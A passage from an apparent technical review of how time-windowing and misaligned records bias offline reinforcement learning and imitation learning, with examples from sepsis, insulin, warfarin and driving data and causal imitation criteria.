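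Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, argues that when a study is not randomised and lacks important measurements from before treatment, adjusting for a variable measured after treatment may be advisable in two circumstances. In the first, the later variable can plausibly stand in for the missing measurement, as a test score from the second year of high school might stand in for one from before high school. In the second, the treated and untreated groups differ greatly in something that the treatment should barely affect, which suggests that they differed before treatment.

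The hospital example shows how this can work. Suppose the doctor, instead of tossing a coin, treats 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. Without any adjustment, the treatment seems to reduce survival by 8 percentage points, because most of the treated patients are severely ill. The true effect is an increase of 10 points. Now suppose that the only pressure reading comes a few minutes after the treatment. Adjusting for it gives different answers depending on how quickly the treatment works:

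| Treated severe cases whose pressure is already normal | Estimated effect on survival |
|---|---|
| none | +10 points |
| 5 per cent | +8 points |
| one third | about 0 |
| half | −3 points |

In this example, a reading taken slightly late is much better than no reading, but one taken very late can reverse the conclusion. Rosenbaum recommends checking how the results change under different plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later variable, as in this table.

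These exceptions apply to estimating an effect from past data. A policy still can't use the later variable as an input, because its value won't be available when the policy has to act. An analyst can use the blood type to compare the treatments fairly, but must then average over blood types to get a rule that a doctor could follow before the lab results arrive.

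## How common is the error in medical data, and does shifting the data fix it?

Hospitals record an intensive-care patient's condition at irregular times. A nurse might note blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis but once an hour when the patient is stable, and laboratory results arrive when they are ready. Most reinforcement learning methods are designed for evenly spaced steps, so researchers usually divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length and reduce each window to one row of data.

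Much of this research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the drop in blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018) used four-hour windows, and most later researchers copied that choice. Of the 13 sepsis studies from 2017 to 2025 that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour windows, two used one-hour windows, and one tried both.

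Each row contains a summary of the patient's readings and a summary of the treatment. In the usual scheme, the treatment is the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose during the window, each sorted into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. If the researcher takes both summaries from the same window, the row combines a treatment with readings from before and after it. Suppose a patient has these blood pressures, in millimetres of mercury:

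01:00: 72 → 03:00: 70 → 05:00: 52 → 05:10: vasopressor → 06:00: 68 → 07:00: 72 → 09:00: 74 → 11:00: 74

The average blood pressures for the three four-hour windows from midnight are 71, 64 and 74. The doctor gave the vasopressor in the second window, so that row is recorded as "64, vasopressor". But the pressure was 52 when the doctor acted, and two of the three readings in the average came after the drug had raised it. The learner will compare this patient with untreated patients who were less ill and whose pressure was about 64 without the drug. As in the invented hospital, the treatment will look worse than it is.

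### How many studies made the mistake

Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Off by a Beat*, checked how sepsis studies aligned readings with treatments. According to Emory University's May 2026 announcement, about 80 per cent of the papers they examined had misaligned them, including some of their own. Policies learned from misaligned data gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of the possible patient states. In simulation, these policies did not change mortality, while policies trained on correctly aligned data reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent.

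Research on driving, games and robots has not directly tested a same-step effect, and these simulations come closest to doing so. The size of the benefit depends on how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones, so the 8 to 10 per cent is not a forecast for any hospital. The 80 per cent figure is for sepsis papers, and the rate in other areas of medicine could be quite different.

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to healthcare between 2016 and 2026. In 43 of them, the researchers converted irregular records into regular time steps. These 43 may not all contain the error, because a researcher can use regular time steps and still put the readings before the treatment. But few of the 50 studies included a test that could have exposed it. Three tested their policies prospectively in people, and two used a simulated environment. The other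 45 relied entirely on historical data, and off-policy evaluation can rank a worse policy first when the rows are misaligned.

The mistake may have spread through shared code. Researchers often start from someone else's code for preparing the data, as Sun and Tang did with two public code bases, and can easily overlook a choice made early in that code.

### Moving the treatment one window later

The simplest correction is to pair each summary of readings with the treatment from the following window. Sun and Tang write the boundaries between windows as:

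tₖ = t₀ + kΔt

Here t₀ is the start of the record and Δt is the length of a window. Let oₖ be the summary of the readings in row k and aₖ the treatment. The misaligned version takes both from the same window:

oₖ from [tₖ, tₖ₊₁) and aₖ from [tₖ, tₖ₊₁)

The shifted version, which Sun and Tang use, is:

oₖ from [tₖ, tₖ₊₁) and aₖ from [tₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₂)

The square bracket means the window includes its start time, and the round bracket means it excludes its end time. With four-hour windows starting at midnight, o₀ summarises the readings from 00:00 up to 04:00, and a₀ is the treatment from 04:00 up to 08:00.

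If the recorded times are right, every reading in oₖ comes before every treatment in aₖ, so the state cannot contain a same-step effect. It does contain effects of aₖ₋₁, the treatment given while the nurses were taking those readings. A policy can legitimately use these lagged effects.

The state also needs to include earlier treatments. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) compares sepsis policies trained on the records of 7,956 patients, with and without a running total of past doses in the state. Without the total, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Lu and colleagues argue that leaving out past doses hides the dangers of accumulated treatment, such as fluid on the lungs. To prevent leakage, a researcher might delete everything that treatment had influenced, but this would risk the same result.

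The shift removes the leak, but it also separates a treatment from the reading that prompted it. For the patient above, the shifted row pairs the vasopressor with the average from before 04:00:

| How the data pair readings with treatment | Pressure in the state | Pressure in the next state | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| same window | 64 | 74 | +10 |
| shifted by one window | 71 | 64 | −7 |
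| actual times | 52 | 68 | +16 |

In the shifted data, the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to a patient with a satisfactory blood pressure of 71, after which the pressure fell to 64. The shift has made the reading of 52, which prompted the treatment, part of the treatment's apparent result. If many records follow this pattern, a model trained on them will predict that vasopressors lower blood pressure.

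The shift also affects how quickly a policy can react. If the hospital runs the policy on its training schedule, the policy chooses a treatment at 04:00 and again at 08:00, so it can't respond to the fall at 05:00 until three hours later.

### Insulin changes that seem to come before their cause

Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in real records. They used MIMIC-IV, a database from a hospital in Massachusetts, and selected 12,238 intensive-care patients who were receiving insulin continuously through a drip. They then looked for two kinds of event:

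- a blood glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L, followed by an increase in the insulin rate (39,342 pairs)
- a reading below 3.9 mmol/L, followed by a decrease or a stop (2,049 pairs)

They divided the records into windows of one, two, three and four hours, and shifted the data so that each insulin rate was matched with the readings from the previous window. In over 70 per cent of the pairs of a reading and the insulin change it prompted, both fell in the same window, so the shifted data put the reading after the change. This share increased with the length of the window.

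The typical delays explain why even one-hour windows did so badly. The median time from a high reading to an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. If a reading is equally likely to come at any point in the hour, the chance that an event 14 minutes later falls in the same hour is:

1 − 14/60 = 77 per cent

The chance is 94 per cent for a four-hour window. Windows would have to be 28 minutes long to reduce it to 50 per cent.

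Frost and colleagues had to infer which readings prompted which changes in the insulin rate. They paired a reading with a change if the rate moved in the expected direction within four hours, so some pairs may be coincidences. The short median delays suggest that most of the changes were real responses.

Windows caused two other problems, whether or not the data were shifted. Averaging hid many episodes of high or low glucose, because a reading of 3 and a reading of 13 average to a healthy 8. Many windows also contained two or more changes to the insulin rate, which then appeared in the data as one decision.

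### A trial on simulated patients

To measure how much this harms a policy, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. They used 18 virtual patients for training, 6 for choosing between versions of a policy, and 6 for the final test. A policy trained by trial and error in the simulator stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor, setting the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

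The records of this simulated doctor came to 10 million ten-minute steps. Frost and colleagues prepared them in four ways:

- **Original decisions** kept the real intervals between the doctor's choices.
- **Ten-minute decisions** treated every step as a new choice, even when the doctor had left the insulin rate alone.
- **Two-hour windows** averaged the readings and insulin rates, with the readings taken from the preceding window.
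- **Four-hour windows** did the same over a longer period.

They trained a behaviour clone and two kinds of offline reinforcement learning policy on each version, 50 times each, and used the trained policies to treat the test patients. The two reinforcement learning methods did best with the original decisions, and both beat the simulated doctor. Results got progressively worse with ten-minute decisions, two-hour windows and four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the doctor it had learned from, and some earned returns 60 per cent lower than policies trained on the original decisions. Almost every simulated treatment by a behaviour clone trained on windows ended early because the patient's glucose had reached a dangerous extreme.

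Frost and colleagues then estimated each policy's performance from the records alone, using fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict a policy's total reward. For policies trained on windows, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the actual returns. A researcher with only the historical data would have seen a large improvement over the doctor when there was none. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the two versions that did not average the readings, which suggests that the averaging, rather than the evaluation method, caused most of the error.

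Frost and colleagues had already shifted the windows, so these losses come from problems other than same-step leakage: reversed order, hidden extremes, merged decisions, and a mismatch between the regular steps in the data and the irregular times at which the policy had to act. The trial had no unshifted version for comparison, so it does not show whether the shift helped. Its results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues, because shifted windows can be better than unshifted ones and still be much worse than the original times.

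The simulation may exaggerate the damage. The doctor made a new choice every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged three to four decisions. The loss should be smaller where doctors change treatment less often. Frost and colleagues also point out that their simulator provides fewer kinds of reading than a hospital does, which may make a policy more sensitive to losing detail in any one of them.

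The poor results with ten-minute decisions need a different explanation, because that version kept every reading in its proper place. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulated over the larger number of decisions. Latching may also have contributed. The policy could see the current insulin rate, and in roughly 85 per cent of the ten-minute steps the correct prediction was to repeat it. Wen and colleagues identified these two conditions for policies that copy their own last action, but nobody tested for copying here.

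### Why more patients would not help

In Schulam and Saria's spring simulation, averaging over long windows reversed the sign of the estimated effect of a push. They had given the models the correct values for how the spring moved and how noisy the readings were, so the models had to estimate only the effect of the push. The wrong sign therefore came from the averaging, not from a poor model of the spring.

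Adding more patients to a hospital database would not correct such an error, because averaging would remove the same details from every new record. Suppose that patients with a window average of 8 mmol/L are split equally between those whose glucose was steady and those whose glucose swung between 3 and 13. Doctors toss a coin to decide whether to raise the insulin, and half of the patients do well whether or not they receive more. A researcher wants to evaluate a policy that raises the insulin only for steady patients.

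Steady patients may do well only with more insulin and swinging patients only without it, in which case everyone would do well under the policy. If the reverse is true, everyone would do badly. Both cases produce the same table of averages, treatments and outcomes, however many patients it includes.

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves a general version of this point for single decisions. The result uses the importance weight π(a | h) / b(a | h), where h is the patient's full history before the decision. If histories with different weights share the same summary, the policy's value cannot be determined for some possible data. In the insulin example, the weight for raising the dose is 2 for steady patients and 0 for swinging ones, but both have the summary "8".

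The proof also suggests a partial repair. A summary needs to preserve only the differences between patients that change the weights. Adding the lowest reading in each window would separate the steady patients from the swinging ones. Lee and colleagues used video-recommendation data to test an automatic method for choosing such extra labels. In each of 24 tasks, they measured the width of the range of answers the data left open, averaged over comparisons between pairs of policies. Allowing up to 64 labels for each summary reduced this average width by a median of 93 per cent. The method needs the original histories and a list of the policies to compare, so the hospital would have to apply it before discarding the details.

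### Ending the window at the treatment

Lu and colleagues used a different correction, which keeps the reading that prompted the treatment. They started with one-hour windows. If a doctor gave a treatment partway through a window, they ended the window at that moment and moved later readings to the next one. For the patient whose pressure fell at 05:00, the window before the vasopressor would run from 04:10 to 05:10 and contain only the reading of 52. The readings of 68 and 72 would come afterwards.

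They describe this procedure as rare in reinforcement learning research but necessary to avoid adjusting for variables measured after treatment. It can also introduce a new form of leakage, because windows without a treatment end on the hour, while many windows before a treatment end at odd times such as 05:10. A model given the exact time could learn that an odd time means a treatment is about to follow, without using the patient's readings. Researchers using this method should leave the window's end time out of the inputs.

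### How long should a window be?

The answer depends on how quickly the treatment works. In *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation Methods*, Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020) simulated patients over 257 time points and then kept only every second point, every fourth point and so on. One of their methods worked backwards through the decisions, as in the HIV example. Its estimates were accurate until the gap between points exceeded the delay before treatment affected the readings, and then the error grew. Unlike the error in the spring simulation, this one appeared even when the choice of treatment did not depend on the readings.

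Adams and colleagues recommend making the time window as wide as possible without letting a change of treatment affect readings from the same window. For antibiotics, they consider six hours plausible if the benefit takes at least that long to appear. Vasopressors can raise blood pressure within minutes, so the same rule would require windows only minutes long. The standard sepsis problem includes vasopressors as one of its two treatments, and its conventional four-hour window is far too long for them.

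The rule also suggests that the one-window shift is unnecessary for slow-acting drugs. If a drug takes six hours to work, a reading taken an hour after the dose cannot yet show its effect. Keeping the readings and the dose in the same window then does little harm, while the shift would remove the readings that led the doctor to prescribe the drug.

Adams and colleagues tried windows of one, three and six hours on the records of 9,523 sepsis patients. They compared giving antibiotics within an hour of admission with giving none for the first 13 hours. At every window length, delay led to more failing organ systems about three days after admission. A simple comparison of the two groups showed almost no difference, probably because doctors treated the sicker patients sooner. The rule predicts this agreement between window lengths for a slow treatment, but the agreement is not evidence that long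 windows are safe for fast treatments.

Very short windows make the final weights in importance weighting more variable, because the method multiplies together one ratio for each decision and shorter windows divide the same stay into more decisions. In the simulation by Adams and colleagues, the variance of this method rose sharply for the longest sequences. Its estimates also became biased, because so few patients started treatment in any one window.

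### Comparing one, two, four and eight hours

Sun and Tang tested the choice of window on 18,377 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, using the shifted alignment throughout. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours and evaluated each on test data with all four step lengths. To evaluate a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated its chosen treatment for four steps. A patient who survived earned a reward of 100, so the estimates in this table are approximately survival percentages:

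| Step length of the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

The doctors scored 94.1. Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall. Only the two-hour policy scored at least as well as the doctors in every row.

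The differences are too small to be conclusive. On one-hour test data, the 95 per cent confidence interval was 93.5 to 97.9 for the one-hour policy and 91.6 to 96.4 for the eight-hour policy. The test set contained roughly 2,750 stays, but after weighting, the estimate for the one-hour policy was about as precise as one based on 48 equally weighted stays. The highest score in the table, 97.6, had a smaller effective sample size of 26.

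The ranking also changed with the training method. Sun and Tang trained the policies in the table with a fixed estimate of the doctors' habits, based on similar recorded cases. When they used a neural network for that estimate instead, the four-hour policy scored highest on eight-hour data and lowest on one-hour data. All of these scores are retrospective estimates from windowed records, and estimates of this kind were far too optimistic in the diabetes trial, so the scores don't show which policy would keep more patients alive.

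Window length changes what a policy recommends. Lu and colleagues found that moving from one-hour to four-hour windows made their main policy recommend vasopressors 40 per cent more often. When they used a different but equally reasonable network to summarise the patient's history, longer windows mainly increased the recommended fluids. They compared only the recommendations, so neither version is known to be better. But a hospital should be wary of advice that switches from one treatment to another because of a programming choice with no medical meaning.

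### Keeping the real decision times

The alternative to windows is to start a new step whenever the doctor makes a decision. The state then contains everything recorded up to that moment, and the next state is the record at the next decision, whether that is ten minutes or three months later. A model with steps of varying length is called a semi-Markov decision process.

Two parts of the ordinary Q-learning calculation have to change. Suppose that d units of time pass between one decision and the next. The reward for the step is the discounted sum of the rewards earned during that time:

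r = p(1) + γp(2) + γ²p(3) + … + γᵈ⁻¹p(d)

The value of the next state is also d units away, so its discount is γ raised to the power d. The learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards:

r + γᵈ × max Q(s′, a′)

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99 if the patient returns tomorrow and by 0.40 if the patient returns in 90 days. An ordinary model that treats every visit as one step would use 0.99 in both cases.

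*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid game to show what can go wrong without this correction. In the game, a single choice moved the player one, two or four squares, depending on where the player was. Ordinary methods, which counted every choice as taking the same time, chose a route with a penalty because it seemed to reach the goal sooner. The semi-Markov versions of the same methods found the best route.

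Fatemi and colleagues then studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors adjust the dose according to a blood test called the INR, which should usually be between 2 and 3. The data covered 28,444 patients, whose visits were one day to three months apart, and 23 days apart on average. When the researchers converted these records to daily steps, a doctor's decision to change the dose was followed by weeks of "maintain the dose" rows. The policy learned from these rows mostly recommended no change. A semi-Markov policy recommended increases and decreases about as often as the doctors did, with a slight preference for increases. That is more plausible, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

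Another fault in the daily version was that Fatemi and colleagues estimated the INR between visits by drawing a straight line from each result to the next, then used these estimates as states. If a patient had an INR of 1.8 on day 0 and 2.8 on day 20, the state for day 10 would be 2.3. Nobody could have calculated that number on day 10, because it depends on the day 20 result, which was affected by the doses taken after day 10. Interpolation between two readings can therefore put an effect of the treatment into the state even when every timestamp is correct.

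The semi-Markov version also needed the straight-line estimate of INR between visits, but only to calculate rewards, which it gave for each day the estimate was between 2 and 3. Using later information is legitimate there because a reward is supposed to measure what happened after the decision. The estimate may still be wrong if the INR rose and fell between visits. Semi-Markov methods cannot avoid this problem when the reward depends on the patient's condition between measurements.

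When Fatemi and colleagues kept ordinary steps and added the elapsed time to the state instead of using the new equations, training on the warfarin data was much worse, with almost no convergence. They attribute this to having too few examples of each combination of condition and elapsed time.

Hospital records also rarely show every decision. They show a change to an insulin drip, but may not show that a doctor checked the glucose and kept the rate the same. If the data contain only the changes, the learner has no examples of deciding to wait. In the diabetes simulation, Frost and colleagues knew when the simulated doctor had made a choice, including when the choice was to change nothing. With real records, researchers would have to guess, perhaps by assuming that the doctor made a decision at every new glucose reading.

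The recorded times must also be accurate. If a nurse takes a reading at 05:00 and enters it at 05:20, after a treatment at 05:10, a database that stores the time of entry will put the reading after the treatment. Wide windows would often hide this error, but a model that uses exact times will learn from the wrong order.

Finally, the timing of decisions contains information about the patient. In the simulation the intervals were random, but real doctors return sooner to patients who worry them. A semi-Markov model can allow for this if the worrying signs are in the record. If a doctor comes back after 20 minutes because a patient looks pale, and nobody records the paleness, the learner cannot infer from the exact time of the visit why the doctor came.

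## How does an effect differ from a hidden common cause?

In the pale patient example, the illness is a hidden common cause of the doctor's early return and the patient's outcome. A brake light stored in the wrong row is instead an effect of the action, and the data may contain everything the learner needs, plus one column it should not have. Papers on causal confusion use "confounder" for both, which makes it hard to tell which remedy applies.

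### Three graphs for one light

A confounder is usually a common cause of two variables. De Haan and colleagues call the brake light a nuisance variable and use "confounder" for the previous state and action together. Shao and colleagues discuss the same example and call the light the confounding variable, but later in the passage they call the hazard on the road the hidden confounder. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, repeat Spencer and colleagues' objection that de Haan and colleagues' examples contain no real confounder.

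These descriptions fit different graphs:

- **Same-step effect:** hazard → brake → light
- **Lagged effect, hazard recorded:** light ← previous state and action → hazard → brake
- **Lagged effect, hazard not recorded:** light ← previous brake ← previous hazard → hazard → brake

In the first graph, nothing confounds the brake and the light. The hazard influences both, but it affects the light only through the brake. In the second, the previous state and action are a common cause, but the data include them. Once the learner knows the current hazard, the light gives no further information about what the driver will do. In the third, the light does give further information, because it is evidence about a hazard the learner can't see. The light is not a confounder in any of the graphs, because no arrow leaves it.

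Shao and colleagues divide hidden confounders into things the expert could observe and disturbances the expert could not. They class the hazard as a disturbance, which is another problem because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian has seen the pedestrian. The classification matters because a learner should copy a response to a hazard but not a swerve caused by a gust of wind.

An experiment on a closed track could show why the light correlates with the brake. At each time step, a coin toss instead of the driver would decide whether the car brakes. If the light still matches the braking at the same step, it is a same-step effect. If it matches the braking one step earlier, it is a lagged effect. If it matches neither, braking never controlled the light, so either the driver had been reacting to the light or something else had been causing both.

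| | Same-step effect | Lagged effect | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner lacks | the true order of events | enough examples where the light and the right action disagree | something that influenced the expert |
| Accuracy on recordings | rises, sometimes to 100% | often rises | rises if another input hints at the missing variable |
| Does randomising the recorded action remove the bias? | no | yes | yes |
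| Main remedy | correct or delete the column | more varied data, or practice | record the missing variable, find inputs that make up for it, or use an instrument |

The row on randomisation concerns estimates of what an action does. Choosing actions at random does not help a learner that is supposed to copy a skilled driver. The first answer in that row is "no" for the same reason that the coin toss in the invented hospital did not prevent post-treatment bias. An effect and a hidden common cause can also occur together, as they did for the policy with a lagged light and a noisy hazard detector.

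### When a model takes its own action as evidence

In the game with the prize and the frog, a model took its own random choice as evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Their example with repeated choices shows how the error can survive evidence against it.

A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model is given all these numbers but not which arm is best, so it starts with a probability of 0.2 that any given arm is the best.

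Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives:

P(arm 3 is best | pull, loss) ∝ P(arm 3 is best) × P(pull | arm 3 is best) × P(loss | arm 3 is best, pull)

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the middle factor drops out, because the model chose the arm without knowing which was best:

P(arm 3 is best | do(pull), loss) ∝ P(arm 3 is best) × P(loss | arm 3 is best, pull)

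The two calculations move in opposite directions when arm 3 keeps losing:

| Losses in a row on arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as the expert's | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

A loss divides the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by three. But the first calculation also treats the pull as an expert's decision, which multiplies those odds by six, so every losing pull doubles them. The model therefore becomes more confident in arm 3 whether the pull wins or loses.

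Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each method, in which arm 1 is the best. When the model treated its pulls as the expert's, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds in one run, although it won only five times. It mostly pulled arm 2 in another run and found arm 1 in the third. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was pulling arm 1 nearly every time by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

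Deleting the past pulls from the model's inputs would not help, because a win is uninformative without a record of which arm produced it. The model has to keep each pull as an input and drop only the inference about why someone chose that arm. An engineer can, however, delete the input column for a brake light that shows the action taken in the same step.

Dropping the factor is right only if the hidden fact came before the choice. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The choice determines where the prize is, and a model that ignored this would be wrong. The recorded choices and prizes could look the same if the host had placed the prize first, so someone has to supply the order of events.

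The error is small when other observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes had glass lids, the model would see the prize and learn nothing more from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be more serious for a language model that has little other information about what a user knows or wants. In their invented example, a restaurant chatbot says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own statement as evidence about the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

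### Which inputs make exact imitation possible?

A brake light can also cause braking, if it is on the car in front. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a learner trained on drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which the drivers react to.

In a simple version by Bareinboim and colleagues, the car in front slows down half the time, and the driver behind accelerates exactly when it doesn't, always earning a reward of 1. The footage shows only that the driver accelerates half the time. A behaviour clone reproduces the recorded probabilities perfectly by accelerating at random half the time, but it earns only 0.5 on average.

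Zhang and colleagues worked out when missing information makes exact imitation impossible. Let X be the action and Y the reward, which the learner never sees. A set of inputs Z satisfies their imitation backdoor criterion, or π-backdoor criterion, if it meets two conditions:

1. The policy can observe every variable in Z, and X does not affect any of them.
2. After deleting every arrow that leaves X, Z blocks every remaining path between X and Y.

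Knowing a variable usually blocks a path that runs through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider blocks the path as long as neither it nor any of its effects is known, and knowing the collider's value can open the path.

If some set Z meets both conditions, a policy that copies P(X | Z) gets the same reward as the expert in every model that fits the graph. If no such set exists, no policy learned from the recordings and the graph alone is guaranteed to match the expert's reward in all of those models.

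For a same-step brake light with a visible hazard, the graph is hazard → brake → light, with further arrows from the hazard and the brake to the reward. Deleting the arrows out of the brake leaves one path:

brake ← hazard → reward

Knowing the hazard blocks this path, so the hazard alone is a valid input. Adding the light still meets the second condition, because deleting the arrow from the brake disconnects the light from everything else. Only the first condition excludes the light, so a program that checked only the second could approve a policy that copies the light.

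The criterion also depends on the graph being correct. If an engineer trusts the row numbers and draws hazard → light → brake, the light is no longer an effect of the brake in the graph, and conditioning on it blocks the path from the brake back to the hazard. The light then satisfies the criterion as the only input, but the resulting policy never brakes for a pedestrian if the light starts off.

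A lagged light meets the first condition because it comes before the present action. If the learner can see the hazard, the hazard is a valid input with or without the light. If the learner has only a noisy detector of the hazard, the path through the hazard stays open and no set of inputs is valid.

That verdict is correct but not very useful to an engineer choosing a policy. The earlier detector policy braked for most hazards and the combined policy never braked, but both fail the criterion, which does not rank them.

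The second condition can exclude an input that the first allows. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, describe a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. The compass reading comes before the action, so it meets the first condition, but it is a collider:

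action ← direction → compass ← wind → reward

A learner that uses the compass opens this path and may learn turns that work only in the recorded wind. In the tests by Tagor and colleagues, methods that ignored the causal graph almost never reached the goal. Two new methods that used the graph to choose their inputs averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate.

Choosing the right inputs was not enough. A behaviour clone with those inputs achieved 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent in a longer task with a humanoid robot. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that accumulate. They knew the causal graph because they designed the simulated tasks, whereas an engineer with real driving logs would have to work it out.

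### Imitating a series of actions

A policy can copy each of an expert's actions correctly and still fail at the whole task. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example equivalent to a game with two hidden coins. The expert sees the first coin and chooses heads or tails to match it. A display then shows whether the two coins differ, and the expert chooses again, picking heads if they differ and tails if they match. To win, the expert's two choices must differ if the second coin is heads and match if it is tails. This strategy always wins.

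A learner sees the display but neither coin, so its first choice is a guess. If it then follows the display as the expert did, it wins only half the time, and no other strategy does better. The expert's second choice worked because the expert's first choice matched the first coin. As with the slot machine, the learner's own choice gives no information about that coin.

Kumor and colleagues' sequential criterion allows for this. For each action, starting with the last, it replaces the expert's later decisions in the graph with the learner's and then checks the paths. Each input must come before the action that uses it. An action also passes if it no longer affects the reward given the learner's later actions. For example, a learner may be unable to copy a driver's choice of lane, but this doesn't matter if the learner later moves into the correct lane from whichever lane it is in.

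Bareinboim and colleagues tested the criterion on 10,000 random models for each of four graphs. In the three graphs where exact imitation was possible, the average gap between the learner's reward and the expert's was at most 0.05 per cent when the learner used inputs chosen by the criterion, and up to 0.26 per cent when it used every available input. Examples like the coin game, where the learner loses half the reward, are therefore closer to worst cases than to typical ones.

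The criterion can also require a lagged variable. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) studies a driving graph in which the data omit tail lights and road slipperiness. The current state is a collider between the previous action and the hidden road conditions, so a learner that uses only the current state opens a path to the reward. Adding the previous state and action blocks that path.

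In one numerical example, the driver's best action depends only on recent history, and the current state mixes that history with a random road condition. A cloned policy that receives only the current state earns 0.5, while one that also receives the history can earn the full reward of 1. Removing all information about past actions from a policy's input to prevent latching could therefore make the policy worse.

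### Using an earlier state as an instrument

Zhang and colleagues' criterion makes no assumptions about the equations behind the arrows. Stronger assumptions can make imitation possible where the criterion fails. Swamy and colleagues consider a pilot who flies a drone in a persistent wind. The recorded action is the heading the pilot intended plus the wind's effect, and each gust affects two actions in a row:

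aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The gust uₜ₋₁ also helped push the drone to its current position, sₜ. The positions and actions in the learner's data are therefore correlated partly because of the wind.

Suppose that sₜ is the drone's distance in metres to the right of its intended path, that each action moves it sideways by aₜ, and that the pilot tries to correct half the distance at every step. The true rule is then π(s) = −0.5s. If the gusts are independent with a variance of 1, the position has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the disturbance in the action. With unlimited data, a behaviour clone learns the slope:

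−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25

The clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, it is typically 2.8 metres from the path, compared with 2 metres for the pilot.

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes an input but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance. The previous position, sₜ₋₁, qualifies because the gusts in aₜ came after it. Averaging over the recordings gives:

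average of (sₜ₋₁ × aₜ) / average of (sₜ₋₁ × sₜ) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5

This is the pilot's true rule, recovered without measuring the wind. Swamy and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks and curved relationships. The method depends on four assumptions:

- The earlier state is unrelated to the disturbance in the present action. This fails if gusts last longer than the engineer thinks.
- The earlier state affects the action only through the current state. This fails if the pilot also reacts directly to where the drone was before.
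- The earlier state helps to predict the current one.
- The disturbance is added to the intended action. If it instead changes how strongly the pilot reacts, the data can generally give only upper and lower limits for the rule.

Shao and colleagues allow a disturbance to last up to k steps by using the history from k steps earlier as the instrument. Their policy also uses the whole history to infer what the expert could see but the learner can't. In simulations of airline ticket pricing and three moving robots, the policy came closer to the expert than the other methods they tested. Its performance fell as they increased k from 1 to 20, because older history is less predictive of the present. They acknowledge that engineers generally can't verify k from the data, and that the method may not suit healthcare, where disturbances often don't simply add to the action.

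An instrument can't stop the learner from copying a brake light that comes on in the same step as the braking. If the light and brake columns are identical, the two averages in the formula are equal, so any instrument gives a slope of 1. The second assumption fails because earlier events affect the braking without going through the light. An instrument also can't supply information about a hazard that the driver saw but the sensors missed. The method removes disturbances that the expert did not intend, whereas the hazard was the driver's reason for braking.

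## What can be fixed with recorded data alone?

When the brake and light columns of a dataset match in every row, swapping their labels produces the same dataset. A program that inferred from the numbers alone that braking turns on the light would infer the opposite after the swap. More data would not help, because the new rows would also match.

If the light were faulty, the columns recording the action and the light would differ. But as with the film of the driver, the recorded frequencies would fit equally well whether the action causes the light or the light causes the action.

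### Why causal discovery fails here

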